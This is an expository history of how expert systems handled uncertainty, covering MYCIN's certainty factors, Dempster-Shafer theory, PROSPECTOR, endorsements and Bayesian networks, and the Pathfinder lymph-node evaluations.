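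The CF model applies the principles of detachment and locality to uncertain rules. Both principles hold for a logical rule such as "if two lines are parallel, they do not intersect". Detachment means that anyone who knows that two lines are parallel can conclude that they never meet, however they found out that the lines are parallel. Locality means that the conclusion holds whatever else they know.

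Heckerman shows what can go wrong with a story about a burglar alarm, adapted from one by Jin Kim and Judea Pearl. Mr. Holmes is away from home when his neighbour Watson, a practical joker, telephones to say that Holmes's burglar alarm is ringing. A more reliable neighbour, Mrs. Gibbons, reports the same. Three rules cover the situation:

- If Watson calls, then the alarm is ringing (CF 0.5).
- If Gibbons calls, then the alarm is ringing (CF 0.9).
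- If the alarm is ringing, then there is a burglary (CF 0.99).

The two calls combine to give a CF of 0.95 for the alarm, and the third rule turns this into 0.94 for a burglary. So far the model works well, and in one respect better than simple Bayes. Simple Bayes would treat the calls as independent signs of a burglary, whereas the CF rules place the alarm between the calls and the burglary. This is more accurate because both neighbours are reacting to the alarm, so even if Holmes knew there was a burglary, Watson's call would make a call from Gibbons more likely.

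Holmes now remembers that earthquakes can set off his alarm, and he hears on the radio that there has been one. This calls for two more rules, from the newscast to an earthquake (0.9998) and from an earthquake to the alarm (0.95). The news should make Holmes more confident that the alarm is ringing but less confident that there has been a burglary, because the earthquake would explain the alarm. But under these rules the CF for a burglary rises from 0.94 to 0.99. If neither neighbour had called, the newscast alone would give a burglary a CF of 0.9998 × 0.95 × 0.99 = 0.94, the same as the two telephone calls did.

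Detachment fails here because the support for a burglary depends on why Holmes believes that the alarm is ringing. The neighbours' calls are effects of the alarm, so he can soundly reason back from them to the alarm and then to a burglar. An earthquake is a rival cause of the alarm, so if he expects the alarm to be ringing because of an earthquake, that gives him no reason to suspect a burglar. The rule "if the alarm is ringing, then there is a burglary" treats both cases the same way, since the program gives it only a CF for the alarm.

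Adding a rule that counts an earthquake as evidence against a burglary, with a CF of −0.7, say, would not fix the problem, because the right correction depends on whether the neighbours have called. If they have, the earthquake explains the alarm, and Holmes should worry less about burglars. If nobody has called, an earthquake has no bearing on whether there is a burglar. The new rule applies equally in both cases, so locality fails as well. A builder could look for a CF that exactly cancels the false support coming through the alarm (about −0.94 in this example), but would have to change it whenever anyone edited the rules that produce that support, which defeats the purpose of having separate rules.

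The alternative is to write a rule for every combination of observations. In their one-neighbour version of the story, Heckerman and Horvitz give a burglary a CF of 0.8 if there is a call but no earthquake report, and 0.1 if there are both. Two more rules cover the cases without a call. If the radio reception is poor and Holmes must infer the earthquake from ten small clues, each present or absent, the clues alone have 1,024 combinations.

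The same problem arises whenever one effect has several possible causes. A car that won't start may have a dead battery or an empty tank. If the radio is dead too, that suggests the battery is the cause and makes an empty tank less likely. Such cases are common in medicine because many diseases share symptoms.

Heckerman attributes the contrast with logic to the details that a number leaves out. A burglary doesn't always set off the alarm, because a wire may be broken or the burglar may know how to disable it. One number summarizes all such possibilities, so the program no longer has the details when it combines that number with others.

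### Three reports from one source

Detachment also fails when several pieces of evidence come from the same source. Heckerman borrows an example from Max Henrion about the 1986 nuclear accident at Chernobyl. Radio, television and a newspaper all report that thousands of people have died. A listener's belief should rise sharply with three separate reports, but much less if all three are based on the same telephone interview.

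Suppose the prior odds of thousands of deaths are 1 to 100, and each report is five times as likely if the deaths occurred as if they did not. Three independent reports multiply the odds by 5 × 5 × 5 = 125, which raises them to 125 to 100, a probability of about 56%. If the three journalists repeated one interview, the odds rise only to 5 to 100, a probability of about 5%.

In the CF model, a likelihood ratio of 5 corresponds to a CF of 0.8, and three such rules combine to give 0.992 in both situations. Anyone who reads 0.992 as a probability would think the claim is almost certain, but even with three independent reports it is only slightly more likely than not.

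In MYCIN, counting evidence twice could also lift a conclusion over the 0.2 cutoff, from "unknown" to "known". If two findings reflect the same underlying fact and each has a rule with a CF of 0.15, either rule alone leaves the conclusion unknown. Together they give 0.28, so the program treats the conclusion as known even though the second finding adds no new information. The model can also err in the other direction, by undercounting findings that seldom occur together. The same double counting happens when someone treats several matching answers from one language model as independent confirmation.

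### The builders' reply

MYCIN's builders admitted in *Major Lessons from This Work* that overlapping rules conflicted with the model's assumption of independence. But the overlap guarded against missing tests and against wrong data, such as a reading from an instrument that needed recalibrating or a box ticked by mistake. They expected correct data to agree with each other more than wrong data would.

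This is a good reason to have overlapping rules, but it doesn't show how to combine them. Suppose that two findings carry exactly the same information, worth a CF of 0.5. If each has its own rule with that CF, the program is right when either finding is missing, but reaches 0.75 when both are present. The builders' remedy, choosing CFs with the overlap in mind, is only a compromise, because no fixed pair of CFs is right in both cases. Lowering each to 0.29 gives about 0.5 when both findings are present, but only 0.29 when one is missing. Redundancy also protects only against unrelated errors. If the interview behind the three Chernobyl reports is wrong, the reports will still agree.

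The builders' remaining defences depend more on the kind of problem MYCIN solved. Adams thought the program had probably escaped trouble because its chains of reasoning were short and its hypotheses simple. Each link adds another assumption of independence, so errors build up less in a short chain. The builders also needed only rough groups of likely organisms, because one drug can cover several. If double counting raises an organism's CF from 0.75 to 0.9, the prescription is usually the same. If it adds an organism that should not be on the list, the patient may receive an unnecessary antibiotic, which is often a smaller mistake than leaving a dangerous infection untreated.

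The reply therefore holds reasonably well for choosing antibiotics, where MYCIN's advice had stood up to a blind test. It is much weaker when the leading hypotheses need different treatments, as Hodgkin's disease and mononucleosis do, because their ranking then matters. It also fails if users rely on the certainty factor itself to decide whether to order another test.

### Later disputes

Heckerman showed what CFs could mean by replacing their original definition. L. C. van der Gaag regarded his version as a counterproposal and returned to the original. *The Certainty Factor Model and its Basis in Probability Theory* (van der Gaag, 1988) checks each of MYCIN's formulas against that definition. The formula for combining rules is correct if all the evidence points the same way and is independent in certain respects. For evidence in favour of a disease, the findings must be independent both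 in the whole population and among people without the disease. When some findings count for a hypothesis and others against it, the formula is inconsistent with the definition.

Adams had derived similar results, but he had not seen how restrictive the assumptions are together. For evidence against a disease, the findings must be independent among people who have it. Van der Gaag showed that if findings are independent in the whole population, among people with the disease and among people without it, then either the diagnosis was certain from the start or at least one finding is irrelevant. This is because two symptoms of one disease tend to occur in the same people, so they cannot be independent in the whole population.

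Van der Gaag also disagreed with Adams about rules with several conditions, for which MYCIN used the lowest of the conditions' CFs. Adams had pointed out that this gives a wrong answer if the conditions exclude each other. If an organism has a CF of 0.74 for being *E. coli* and 0.7 for being *Bacteroides*, the formula gives a CF of 0.7 for being both, which is impossible. Nobody would write a rule requiring both, and Adams doubted that the formula mattered much in practice. Van der Gaag could find no natural set of assumptions that would justify the formula, and thought it might have a considerable effect because MYCIN used it for every rule with more than one condition.

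In 1985, Heckerman wrote that MYCIN's formula for chains could not have a probabilistic interpretation, but in a later review he called it a close approximation to the laws of probability. Some of the requirements his argument depends on were also his own, because MYCIN's builders had never specified how chains should behave.

One way to avoid his conclusion is to deny that CFs measure belief alone, as the builders did when they described CFs instead as measures of how important it was to act. The proof then no longer applies, but a doctor who sees a CF of 0.9 can't tell whether it reflects strong evidence or a dangerous infection.

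Other researchers tried to establish where the model could still be used. Schocken, in *The Rational and Computational Scope of Probabilistic Rule-Based Expert Systems*, presented a theorem defining the class of problems in which CFs and Bayesian rules correspond. Cruz and Beliakov were still examining the question in 1996. Their paper, *On the Interpretation of Certainty Factors in Expert-Systems*, started from the difficulty that had led the MYCIN group away from Bayes' theorem, which was the large number of conditional probabilities it requires. By then Shortliffe, who had devised the model, and Heckerman, its best-known critic, had together set out its limitations in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks* and recommended Bayesian networks as a promising way to build expert systems.

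## Ways to represent missing evidence separately from doubt

A doctor who gives a disease a probability of 0.5 may have strong evidence both for and against it, or no evidence at all. In a late-1980s survey, *An AI view of the treatment of uncertainty*, Saffiotti similarly notes that "about 60%", "between 40% and 80%" and "exactly 60%" become the same once a program stores them as p = 0.6. In MYCIN, a certainty factor (CF) of 0 could also mean either balanced evidence or none.

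### Uncommitted belief

The best-known remedy was Dempster-Shafer theory. The statistician Arthur Dempster developed its mathematics in the 1960s, and Glenn Shafer extended it to evidence of all kinds in a 1976 book. Shafer (2016) recalls in *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40* that hardly anyone else took up the theory until 1981, when three papers at an AI conference in Vancouver recommended it for reasoning under uncertainty.

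In ordinary probability, a hypothesis and its denial share all the belief, so 0.4 for one means 0.6 for the other. Dempster-Shafer theory allows some belief to stay uncommitted. Suppose a witness who has a 0.4 chance of being reliable testifies that a hypothesis is true. If the witness is reliable, the hypothesis is true; if not, the testimony gives no information about it. The testimony therefore supports the hypothesis to degree 0.4 and its denial to degree 0, leaving 0.6 uncommitted.

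The theory describes this with two measures. Belief in a hypothesis is the total support for it, here 0.4. Plausibility is one minus the belief in its denial, here 1 − 0 = 1. The interval between them runs from 0.4 to 1, and its width is the uncommitted 0.6. With no evidence at all, the interval runs from 0 to 1.

If a second, independent witness with a 0.6 chance of being reliable says the same, the chance that both are unreliable is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The chance that at least one is reliable is therefore 0.76, and belief rises to that value. MYCIN's formula gives the same result for certainty factors of 0.4 and 0.6.

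The two methods differ when the evidence conflicts. Suppose two witnesses each have a 0.7 chance of being reliable, and one testifies for the hypothesis and the other against it. They can't both be reliable, so Dempster's rule discards the case where both are, which has a weight of 0.49, and rescales the remaining weights to add up to one. The result is 0.21/0.51 = 0.41 for the hypothesis, 0.41 against it and 0.18 uncommitted.

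| Evidence | MYCIN's CF | Belief to plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| 0.4 for | 0.4 | 0.4 to 1 |
| 0.4 for and 0.6 for | 0.76 | 0.76 to 1 |
| 0.4 for and 0.8 against | −0.67 | 0.12 to 0.29 |
| 0.7 for and 0.7 against | 0 | 0.41 to 0.59 |

In *The Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence*, a chapter of the 1984 book on MYCIN, Gordon and Shortliffe preferred Dempster's rule partly because it distinguishes balanced evidence from no evidence. They also liked being able to assign belief to a group of diseases. In their example, a patient with jaundice has hepatitis, cirrhosis, gallstones or pancreatic cancer. One finding points with a strength of 0.6 to a problem inside the liver, which means hepatitis or cirrhosis. The theory assigns the 0.6 to the pair without dividing it between the two diseases. If another finding counts against hepatitis with a strength of 0.7, then 0.6 × 0.7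 = 0.42 goes to cirrhosis, the only disease that fits both findings.

The uncommitted belief is still assigned to the listed diseases as a group, though. The theory assumes that the list is complete, so a wide interval does not indicate that the patient might have something else.

### Why MYCIN did not use the theory

Gordon and Shortliffe thought that MYCIN was well suited to Dempster-Shafer theory. Its certainty factors (CFs) could serve unchanged as degrees of support, and Dempster's rule would have corrected one of their faults, because support for one organism would reduce belief in competing organisms. If MYCIN's incompatible CFs of 0.74 for *E. coli* and 0.7 for *Bacteroides* were the only evidence, the rule would turn them into beliefs of 0.46 and 0.38, with 0.16 uncommitted.

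The calculation would also have needed little computing, since each of MYCIN's rules counted for or against a single organism. But Gordon and Shortliffe recognized that much of the evidence was about families of bacteria. For instance, when a finding suggested Enterobacteriaceae, the experts had given separate CFs to a list of organisms, based "more on guesswork than on solid data". Doctors often choose drugs for a whole family without knowing which member is responsible.

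The ability to use such evidence was the theory's main attraction for medicine. To use it properly, however, the group would have had to reorganize the knowledge base around families, and the computation would have grown exponentially with the number of organisms. A list of n organisms has 2ⁿ possible subsets, which for MYCIN's 120 organisms is about 10³⁶. Gordon and Shortliffe left this problem to further research and did not build the theory into MYCIN.

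The heavy computation can be avoided in some cases. Gordon and Shortliffe published an approximate method in 1985 for groups that form a tree, as bacterial families do. Shafer and a student, Roger Logan, then worked out an exact method. Neither method helps if a patient may have several diseases at once, because each combination of diseases then counts as a separate hypothesis. With 600 diseases, there are 2⁶⁰⁰ combinations before any are grouped.

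### Zadeh's two doctors

Lotfi Zadeh, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had a more basic objection to Dempster's rule. In his best-known example, two doctors examine a patient. Doctor A gives meningitis a probability of 0.99 and a brain tumour 0.01. Doctor B gives concussion 0.99 and a brain tumour 0.01. *Zadeh Example*, a guide to a software package for belief functions, confirms that combining their opinions with Dempster's rule makes the tumour certain, even though both doctors think it very unlikely.

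The two opinions are compatible only if the patient has a tumour, and that case has a weight of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The rule discards the other 0.9999 as contradictory, then divides the remaining 0.0001 by itself, which gives the tumour a weight of 1.

One reply is that the inputs are at fault. Doctor A gave concussion zero probability, which amounts to calling it impossible, and doctor B did the same for meningitis. If both are right, only a tumour is left. Bayes' theorem would give the same answer if each opinion were treated as a likelihood and the three diseases had equal priors.

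Shafer's theory allows for doctors' mistakes by discounting a source, which moves some of its belief to the uncommitted share. If each doctor has a 5% chance of being unreliable, Dempster's rule gives meningitis and concussion 0.48 each and the tumour 0.01. *Zadeh Example* reformulates the problem as a small network and gets the same result as a rule that assumes only that at least one doctor is right. That rule assigns 0.98 to "meningitis or concussion" without dividing that belief between the two.

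This is a good answer to the example, but it requires a system's builders to decide how far to trust each source before any conflict arises. The rescaling also hides the conflict from the user. When a program discards 0.9999 of the belief, at least one source is probably wrong, and the user needs to know that. Saffiotti notes that the program could report the discarded share as a measure of how well the sources agree.

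Zadeh and Ralescu argued in *On the Combinability of Evidence in the Dempster-Shafer Theory* that some evidence should not be combined at all. They treat each source as a description of the same population. If one source puts two thirds of the people in group A and one third in group B, and the other does the reverse, no population fits both, so the sources should not be combined. Yen replied in *Can Evidence Be Combined in the Dempster-Shafer Theory* with a different model of the theory, in which this objection does not restrict Dempster's rule.

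Even supporters disagreed about what the intervals meant. *Understanding Evidential Reasoning* (Ruspini, Lowrance and Strat, 1992) interprets them as ranges of possible values for an ordinary probability. Shafer considers that a different theory, and bases belief functions on examples such as a witness who is only sometimes reliable. It was also unclear how to act on an interval. If the interval for cancer runs from 0.1 to 0.6, treatment may be right at one end and wrong at the other, and Saffiotti knew of no general method for deciding.

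The theory also doesn't prevent double counting. Dempster's rule combines the three Chernobyl reports into 0.992, the same value the CF formula gives, even if they all repeat one interview. Shafer required the items of evidence to be "entirely distinct", but whoever applies the rule has to judge whether they are.

### PROSPECTOR's two numbers

Duda, Hart and Nilsson (1976), in *Subjective Bayesian Methods For Rule-Based Inference Systems*, kept Bayes' theorem but took the probabilities from experts because they lacked adequate statistics. PROSPECTOR, an expert system that advised geologists on where to look for ore, used their method. Each of its rules had two likelihood ratios, one for when the evidence is present and one for when it is absent.

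In an invented example, the prior probability of an ore deposit is 0.1, and a rule about a certain mineral has ratios of 9 and 1/9. Finding the mineral raises the probability to 0.5, and establishing that it is absent lowers it to about 0.01. If the geologist hasn't looked, the probability stays at 0.1. The program therefore treats "not there" differently from "not checked". In MYCIN, the absence of a finding counted as evidence only if someone had written a separate rule for it.

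Geologists are often unsure whether they have found the mineral. If the probability that it is present is p, the obvious solution is a weighted average of the two results:

probability of a deposit = p × 0.5 + (1 − p) × 0.01

This works only if the expert's numbers are consistent. The prior of 0.1 and the two ratios together imply that 18% of sites have the mineral. Suppose the expert separately estimated 30%. A geologist who knows nothing about the site would then enter p = 0.3, and the formula would raise the probability of a deposit from 0.1 to about 0.16, even though the geologist has provided no evidence of ore.

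Duda and colleagues avoided this by interpolating along a bent line. At p = 0 the line gives the deposit's probability when the mineral is absent, and at p = 1 it gives 0.5, the probability when the mineral is present. The bend is at the mineral's own prior, 0.3, where the line gives the deposit's prior of 0.1. If the geologist enters 0.65, halfway between 0.3 and 1, the result is 0.3, halfway between 0.1 and 0.5. An answer of "I don't know" therefore leaves the deposit's probability unchanged, although the expert's numbers are still inconsistent.

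PROSPECTOR's experts had to supply two numbers for every rule and a prior for every proposition, while MYCIN's experts supplied only one number per rule. PROSPECTOR's final answer was still a single probability. If it equaled the prior, the user could not tell from the number whether the evidence was balanced or missing.

### Recording the reasons

*A Theory of Heuristic Reasoning About Uncertainty* (Cohen and Grinberg, 1983) argued that numbers were the wrong way to represent uncertainty because they hide the reasons behind them. It describes a man who was convicted on eyewitness testimony before the police caught another man who looked very much like him. The testimony depended on the assumption that people have distinctive appearances. A program that stores only the strength of the testimony has no record of that assumption, so it cannot detect that the testimony is no longer good evidence.

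In 1983, Paul Cohen and Milton Grinberg proposed attaching "endorsements" to each conclusion, labels that record what kind of evidence supports it and what is wrong with that evidence. In their example, an investment advice program called FOLIO estimates a client's interest income at $35,000, but the client reports $40,000. The program's figure is labeled an "assumption" because it depends on today's interest rates, while the client's figure counts as direct evidence. The program can therefore choose the client's figure.

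The system can also revise that choice when the purpose changes. When it calculates the client's total income, about $95,000, the $5,000 discrepancy matters less, so it can use the average of the two figures. The evidence may then leave open whether the client's tax rate is 45% or 50% but still establish that the rate is high. Cohen and Grinberg treated a conclusion as certain or uncertain only in relation to a task.

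Endorsements can show a user what to check next, which neither a probability nor an interval does by itself. But someone has to write rules for ranking and combining them and for passing them along a chain of reasoning, and many of these rules apply only to one field. Cohen and Grinberg acknowledged that it is hard to say whether a drunk eyewitness outweighs a dozen respectable but circumstantial accounts. According to Saffiotti, Cohen's program SOLOMON simply accumulated endorsements, and nobody had a well-developed way to rank them. Cohen later accepted that numbers might help show how strongly an endorsement applied.

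### Fuzzy logic

Fuzzy logic, which Zadeh also invented, addresses vagueness. A patient with a temperature of 38.5°C might belong to the set of people with a "high fever" to degree 0.7. The doctor knows the temperature exactly, so no evidence is missing, and another reading would not settle where "high" begins. MYCIN's builders considered using fuzzy logic for questions such as whether an earlier dose had been "adequate", but decided that it added unnecessary detail.

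### The Bayesian reply

Defenders of probability, such as the statistician Dennis Lindley, argued that it could already separate missing evidence from balanced evidence. A probability based on little evidence would move further in response to new evidence than one based on plenty of balanced evidence. A program can represent this difference by storing a distribution over possible probabilities.

Suppose that a doctor thinks a drug has a 0.5 chance of helping the next patient. The doctor may never have used it, or may have given it to 100 patients, of whom 50 recovered. If every success rate from 0 to 1 was equally likely at the start, the probability of success after s recoveries among n patients is

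(s + 1)/(n + 2)

The estimated probability of recovery is 1/2 for a doctor who has seen no patients take the drug and 51/102, also 1/2, for a doctor who has seen 100. If three more patients take the drug and all recover, the first doctor's estimate rises to 4/5, or 0.8, while the second's rises only to 54/105, or about 0.51. The estimates change by different amounts because the first doctor started with a flat distribution and the second with a narrow peak at 0.5, even though both distributions had the same average.

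A diagnosis has no success rate, but the same idea applies to the results of future tests. If a biopsy is equally likely to change the probability of a disease from 0.5 to 0.95 or to 0.05, the doctor still lacks important evidence. If no available test would change it from 0.5, waiting for more evidence won't help. A wide Dempster-Shafer interval does not show which case applies because, as Saffiotti notes, how vague a probability is is separate from how readily it changes.

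Critics replied that Bayesians still need a prior, even if they have no basis for one. In Saffiotti's example, Francesco will wear black, white or polka dots, and his broken washing machine makes white unlikely. A Bayesian who gives white a probability of 0.2 must divide the other 0.8 between black and polka dots, perhaps equally. If we then learn that Francesco dislikes dark clothes, which rules out black, the probability of white rises to 0.33, although no evidence has favoured it. In the Dempster-Shafer analysis, the interval for white stays at 0 to 0.2. A Bayesian could answer that white should become more likely when one of the two alternatives is ruled out.

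The Bayesian reply works in principle, but it needs more judgments and more computation, because the program must store a whole distribution, or a model of possible tests, instead of one number. Saffiotti thought the reply would satisfy philosophers more than designers of AI systems. Pathfinder, whose designers had also tried a method inspired by Dempster-Shafer theory, did not need a distribution for every probability, because its calculation of what to check next already showed whether more evidence could change the decision.

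## Bayesian networks and why the field moved to probability

MYCIN's builders rejected probability because it seemed to require either more figures than anyone could supply or the false assumption that all findings are independent. Bayesian networks offered a range of options between these extremes. The builder of a network states which variables affect each other directly and supplies probabilities only for those connections. The geneticist Sewall Wright drew similar diagrams in 1921, but AI researchers adopted them only in the 1980s, largely through the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at UCLA.

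### Nodes, arrows and tables

A Bayesian network has one node for each variable, such as whether there has been a burglary. An arrow from one node, called the "parent", to another means that the first variable may directly affect the probability of the second. The arrows cannot form a loop. Each node has a table with its probabilities for every combination of its parents' values, and a node without parents has only a prior.

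The missing arrows matter as much as the ones in the diagram. In the Holmes story, arrows run from the burglary to the alarm and from the alarm to Watson's call, but none runs directly from the burglary to the call. By leaving it out, Holmes asserts that a burglary affects whether Watson calls only through the alarm. If Holmes knows whether the alarm is ringing, learning about the burglary won't change the probability that Watson calls.

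These assertions make it possible to calculate the probability of any complete combination of values by multiplying one entry from each table:

P(all the variables) = the product of P(variable | its parents) over all variables

A full joint probability table for twenty yes-or-no variables needs 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 numbers. In a Bayesian network where no variable has more than three parents, each variable needs at most 2³ = 8 numbers, for a total of at most 160. The simple Bayes model is a network whose only arrows run from the disease to each finding. A builder who knows that two findings depend on each other can add an arrow between them and keep the other arrows as they are.

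The arrows in a Bayesian network usually run from cause to effect, whereas MYCIN's rules ran from evidence to hypothesis. Heckerman cites psychological research showing that people are more comfortable judging how likely a cause is to produce an effect than the reverse. Judgments from cause to effect also stay valid for longer. During an influenza epidemic, a patient with a fever is more likely than usual to have influenza, but influenza causes fever about as often as before. In a network, only the prior for influenza needs to change, while a rule from fever to influenza may have to be revised.

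### The burglar alarm in a network

Suppose that a burglary and an earthquake each have a 1% chance of happening on a given night, independently of each other, and that the alarm rings exactly when at least one of them happens. The chance that it rings is 0.01 + 0.01 − 0.0001 = 0.0199, where the subtraction avoids counting nights with both events twice. A burglary always sets off the alarm, so once Holmes knows that it is ringing, the probability of a burglary is

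0.01 / 0.0199 = 0.50

If he then learns that there has been an earthquake, the probability of a burglary falls back to 1%, because the earthquake would have set off the alarm with or without a burglar. If he learns instead that there was no earthquake, the probability rises to 100%. If he doesn't know whether the alarm is ringing, learning of an earthquake leaves the probability of a burglary at 1%. The network produces all these results without a special rule for earthquakes.

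Heckerman gives Holmes a more realistic network with six variables. It needs 12 probabilities, while a full joint probability table would need 63. The prior probability of a burglary is one in ten thousand, the alarm has a 1% chance of ringing for no apparent reason, and Watson has a 40% chance of calling even if the alarm is silent. The table below compares the network's results with those of the rules. The third column converts the network's change in odds to Heckerman's redefined certainty factor (CF), which is 0.5 when the odds double.

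| What Holmes has heard | CF for a burglary from the rules | Equivalent CF from the network | Probability of a burglary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both neighbours' calls | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.16% |
| Both calls and the earthquake report | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.06% |
| The earthquake report, with no word from the neighbours | 0.94 | 0 | 0.01% |

The rules and the network agree on the two calls because both use the alarm as the link between the burglary and the neighbours, but they disagree once there is a rival cause. The calls multiply the odds of a burglary by 16, but burglaries are so rare in these figures that the probability of one is still well below 1%.

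### Making the calculations fast enough

A program can find any probability in a network by adding up the probabilities of every combination of the other variables, but each added yes-or-no variable doubles the number of combinations. Where arrows between variables are missing, the program can take a shortcut. For example, in a chain of twenty yes-or-no variables, each the parent of the next, finding the probability of the last one by adding up every combination takes 2¹⁹ = 524,288 terms. Working along the chain one link at a time takes four multiplications per link, or 76 in total.

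Pearl's first algorithm, published in 1982, used this idea for networks shaped like trees. Each node exchanged numerical messages with its neighbours until the probabilities settled. Pearl's *Fusion, Propagation, and Structuring in Belief Networks* (1986) described how the links could both store an expert's knowledge and direct the flow of data through the computation. Steffen Lauritzen and David Spiegelhalter published an exact method for more general networks in 1988. *Bayesian Analysis in Expert Systems* (Spiegelhalter, Dawid and colleagues, 1993) demonstrated a general exact method of this kind on a real medical example of moderate complexity.

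The shortcut saves less when many variables depend on each other. The network version of Pathfinder, the lymph-node program, used direct addition within each cluster of dependent features. This took less than a second for most features, but almost 20 minutes for some in the largest cluster. Some networks are still too complex for exact calculation, so programs have to approximate.

### Three methods compared in Pathfinder

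Pathfinder's first version used a method inspired by Dempster-Shafer theory. The team later switched to Bayes' theorem without telling Bharat Nathwani, the pathologist who had supplied the program's knowledge. After a few cases he exclaimed, "What did you do to the program? This is fantastic!"

Researchers at the early workshops on uncertainty in AI had argued that the choice of method made little difference in large systems. To test this, Heckerman, in *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods*, ran a formal comparison, which he published in 1988. He drew 26 cases at random from those that other pathologists had referred to Nathwani, with no two diagnoses the same. A pathology resident examined the tissue and entered the features. Heckerman then gave the same observations, and the same probabilities from Nathwani, to three methods:

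- Simple Bayes assumes that the features are independent within each disease.
- The odds-likelihood method also assumes that they are independent among patients without that disease. It is equivalent to MYCIN's later formula for combining rules, except that it starts from priors and rescales the results to add up to one.
- The "naive Dempster-Shafer" method takes the probability of a disease given each feature alone and combines these figures as if each were separate support for the disease.

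Nathwani first wrote down his own probabilities from the resident's list of features. He then saw the three sets of results, unlabeled and in random order, and rated from 0 to 10 how accurately each reflected his beliefs. He could also revise his own figures. Heckerman dropped two cases in which Nathwani found the observations confusing. In both cases, simple Bayes and the odds-likelihood method had assigned zero to every disease.

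A rating doesn't show whether an error would harm anyone, so Heckerman also measured how harmful each method's leading diagnosis would be. Nathwani imagined having one disease and receiving a diagnosis of another, and stated what chance of immediate, painless death he would accept to be healthy again. For minor harms, such as two weeks of unnecessary antibiotics, he named a price, which Heckerman converted to the same scale. The unit is the micromort, a one-in-a-million chance of death. The loss in the table is how much worse each method's diagnosis was, on average, than the best choice according to Nathwani's revised probabilities. Both averages give more weight to common diseases.

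| Method | Average rating | Same diagnosis as the expert's best choice | Average loss in micromorts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Bayes | 8.52 | 17 of 24 | 831 |
| Odds-likelihood | 7.33 | 17 of 24 | 831 |
| Naive Dempster-Shafer | 0.03 | 12 of 24 | 10,587 |

The naive Dempster-Shafer method was about 10,000 micromorts worse than the others, equivalent to an extra 1% risk of death. This was not a fair test of Dempster-Shafer theory, because the method counted each disease's prior again with every feature and ignored evidence against a disease. Even a feature that ruled out a disease left its score unchanged. Heckerman, who helped devise the method, presented it as a warning of what can happen when novices try to make sense of conflicting literature.

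The comparison between the other two methods is more relevant to certainty factors. They did equally well at choosing a diagnosis, but Nathwani rated the probabilities from simple Bayes higher. A difference this large would arise about 7% of the time if the methods were equally good, so the evidence is suggestive. The result fits the experience with MYCIN, whose prescriptions were good even though its numbers were hard to interpret.

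In all but one case, simple Bayes concentrated more probability on a few diseases. Heckerman explains why with an example of three equally likely hypotheses, under which each new finding has a probability of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2 respectively. After ten such findings, simple Bayes gives the first hypothesis 95%. The odds-likelihood method gives it only 57% and the second 43%, because it treats each finding as evidence for both and adds up the support for each separately. In five of the 24 cases, Nathwani preferred the flatter probabilities. Heckerman thought that both methods had counted overlapping features twice in those cases, which made simple Bayes's probabilities too extreme, but that the odds-likelihood method partly compensated by flattening its probabilities.

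### Building a network with 60 diseases

The obvious remedy was to represent the overlaps in a network, but Nathwani couldn't say how more than 100 features depended on each other across some 60 diseases. He was used to comparing two diseases at a time, and Heckerman based a method on such comparisons in *Probabilistic Similarity Networks* (1991). The expert first draws a graph that links diseases a pathologist might confuse. For each link, the expert draws a small network of the features that distinguish the two diseases, assuming the patient has one or the other. A program then merges the small networks into one.

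A second technique, called a partition, reduced the number of probabilities. For each feature, the expert groups the diseases that the feature doesn't help distinguish and gives one set of probabilities for the whole group. The amount of dead tissue in a lymph node, for example, depends mainly on how aggressive the disease is, so Nathwani grouped diseases by aggressiveness.

| | Pathfinder III (simple Bayes) | Pathfinder IV (network) |
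|---|---|---|
| Probabilities required by the model | 16,620 | 74,854 |
| Probabilities supplied by the expert | 16,620 | 13,736 |
| Hours spent on structure | 8 | 43 |
| Hours spent on probabilities | 35–40 | 39 |

Heckerman compared Pathfinder III, which used simple Bayes, with Pathfinder IV, which used a Bayesian network, on 53 new cases. Nathwani, again without knowing which version had produced the results, gave Pathfinder IV an average rating of 8.94 and Pathfinder III 7.99. When diagnoses were ranked by expected benefit to the patient, Pathfinder IV's first choice matched the one implied by Nathwani's own probabilities in 50 cases, and Pathfinder III's did in 47. The average loss fell from 340 micromorts to 16, although the losses came from so few cases that chance could explain the difference. At Nathwani's price of $20 per micromort, the improvement was worth about $6,000 per patient,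 and Heckerman calculated that the extra 40 hours of work would pay for themselves after three cases.

In twelve cases, Nathwani rated the network much higher. Its handling of dependent features contributed to the higher rating in eight of these, but the user had observed features that depended on each other in only three. In the other five, the network helped because it had split hard questions into easier ones when Nathwani supplied the probabilities. For instance, he first judged which type of large cell would predominate in a disease, then what colour such cells would be, instead of averaging over the cell types in his head.

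Part of the improvement came from better probability estimates rather than from the use of networks. In the 1988 evaluation, Pathfinder III had done badly on many cases because Nathwani had said that certain clusters of cells never occurred in most diseases. He then saw small numbers of them in diseases where he hadn't expected any. If a feature is given a probability of zero in a disease, seeing it rules out that disease however strongly the other evidence supports it, so a mistaken "never" can do much more damage than a mistaken "rarely". Nathwani watched for these clusters in his daily work over the next year and gave better figures for the new version.

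Pathfinder could rely on one further simplification, which is that a patient with two lymph-node diseases almost always has them in separate places, so the program can treat them as separate cases. In general medicine, several diseases may contribute to the same symptom, and a symptom with n possible causes needs 2ⁿ probabilities. A formula called the noisy OR reduces these to n + 1 if each cause acts independently. Suppose, with invented figures, that appendicitis has a 60% chance of causing inflammation of the abdominal lining, a ruptured ectopic pregnancy has a 50% chance, and other factors have a 10% chance. The chance of inflammation in a patient with both diseases is

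1 − 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.82

MYCIN used the same arithmetic to combine supporting rules, but here it gives the probability of an effect from its causes. A network can then apply Bayes' theorem to infer the causes from the effect.

### Comparing the probabilities with outcomes

The Pathfinder tests measured the program's agreement with Nathwani, the expert who had built it, not its calibration. If he was overconfident about some disease, a program that copied his overconfidence would still earn a high rating. Heckerman had considered using the patient's true disease as the standard, but non-specialists misidentified or missed so many features that, by that standard, the difference between the two versions disappeared. The program treated each reported feature as certain, so its probabilities did not account for the chance that the user had misread the slide.

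Medical programs built on patient records had already run into a similar problem. Tim de Dombal's program for diagnosing abdominal pain was right in over 90% of cases in Leeds but never matched that accuracy in other hospitals, even after adjustments for how common each disease was there. One likely reason is that doctors elsewhere used different criteria for findings such as tenderness, so the same word in the program's input meant something different.

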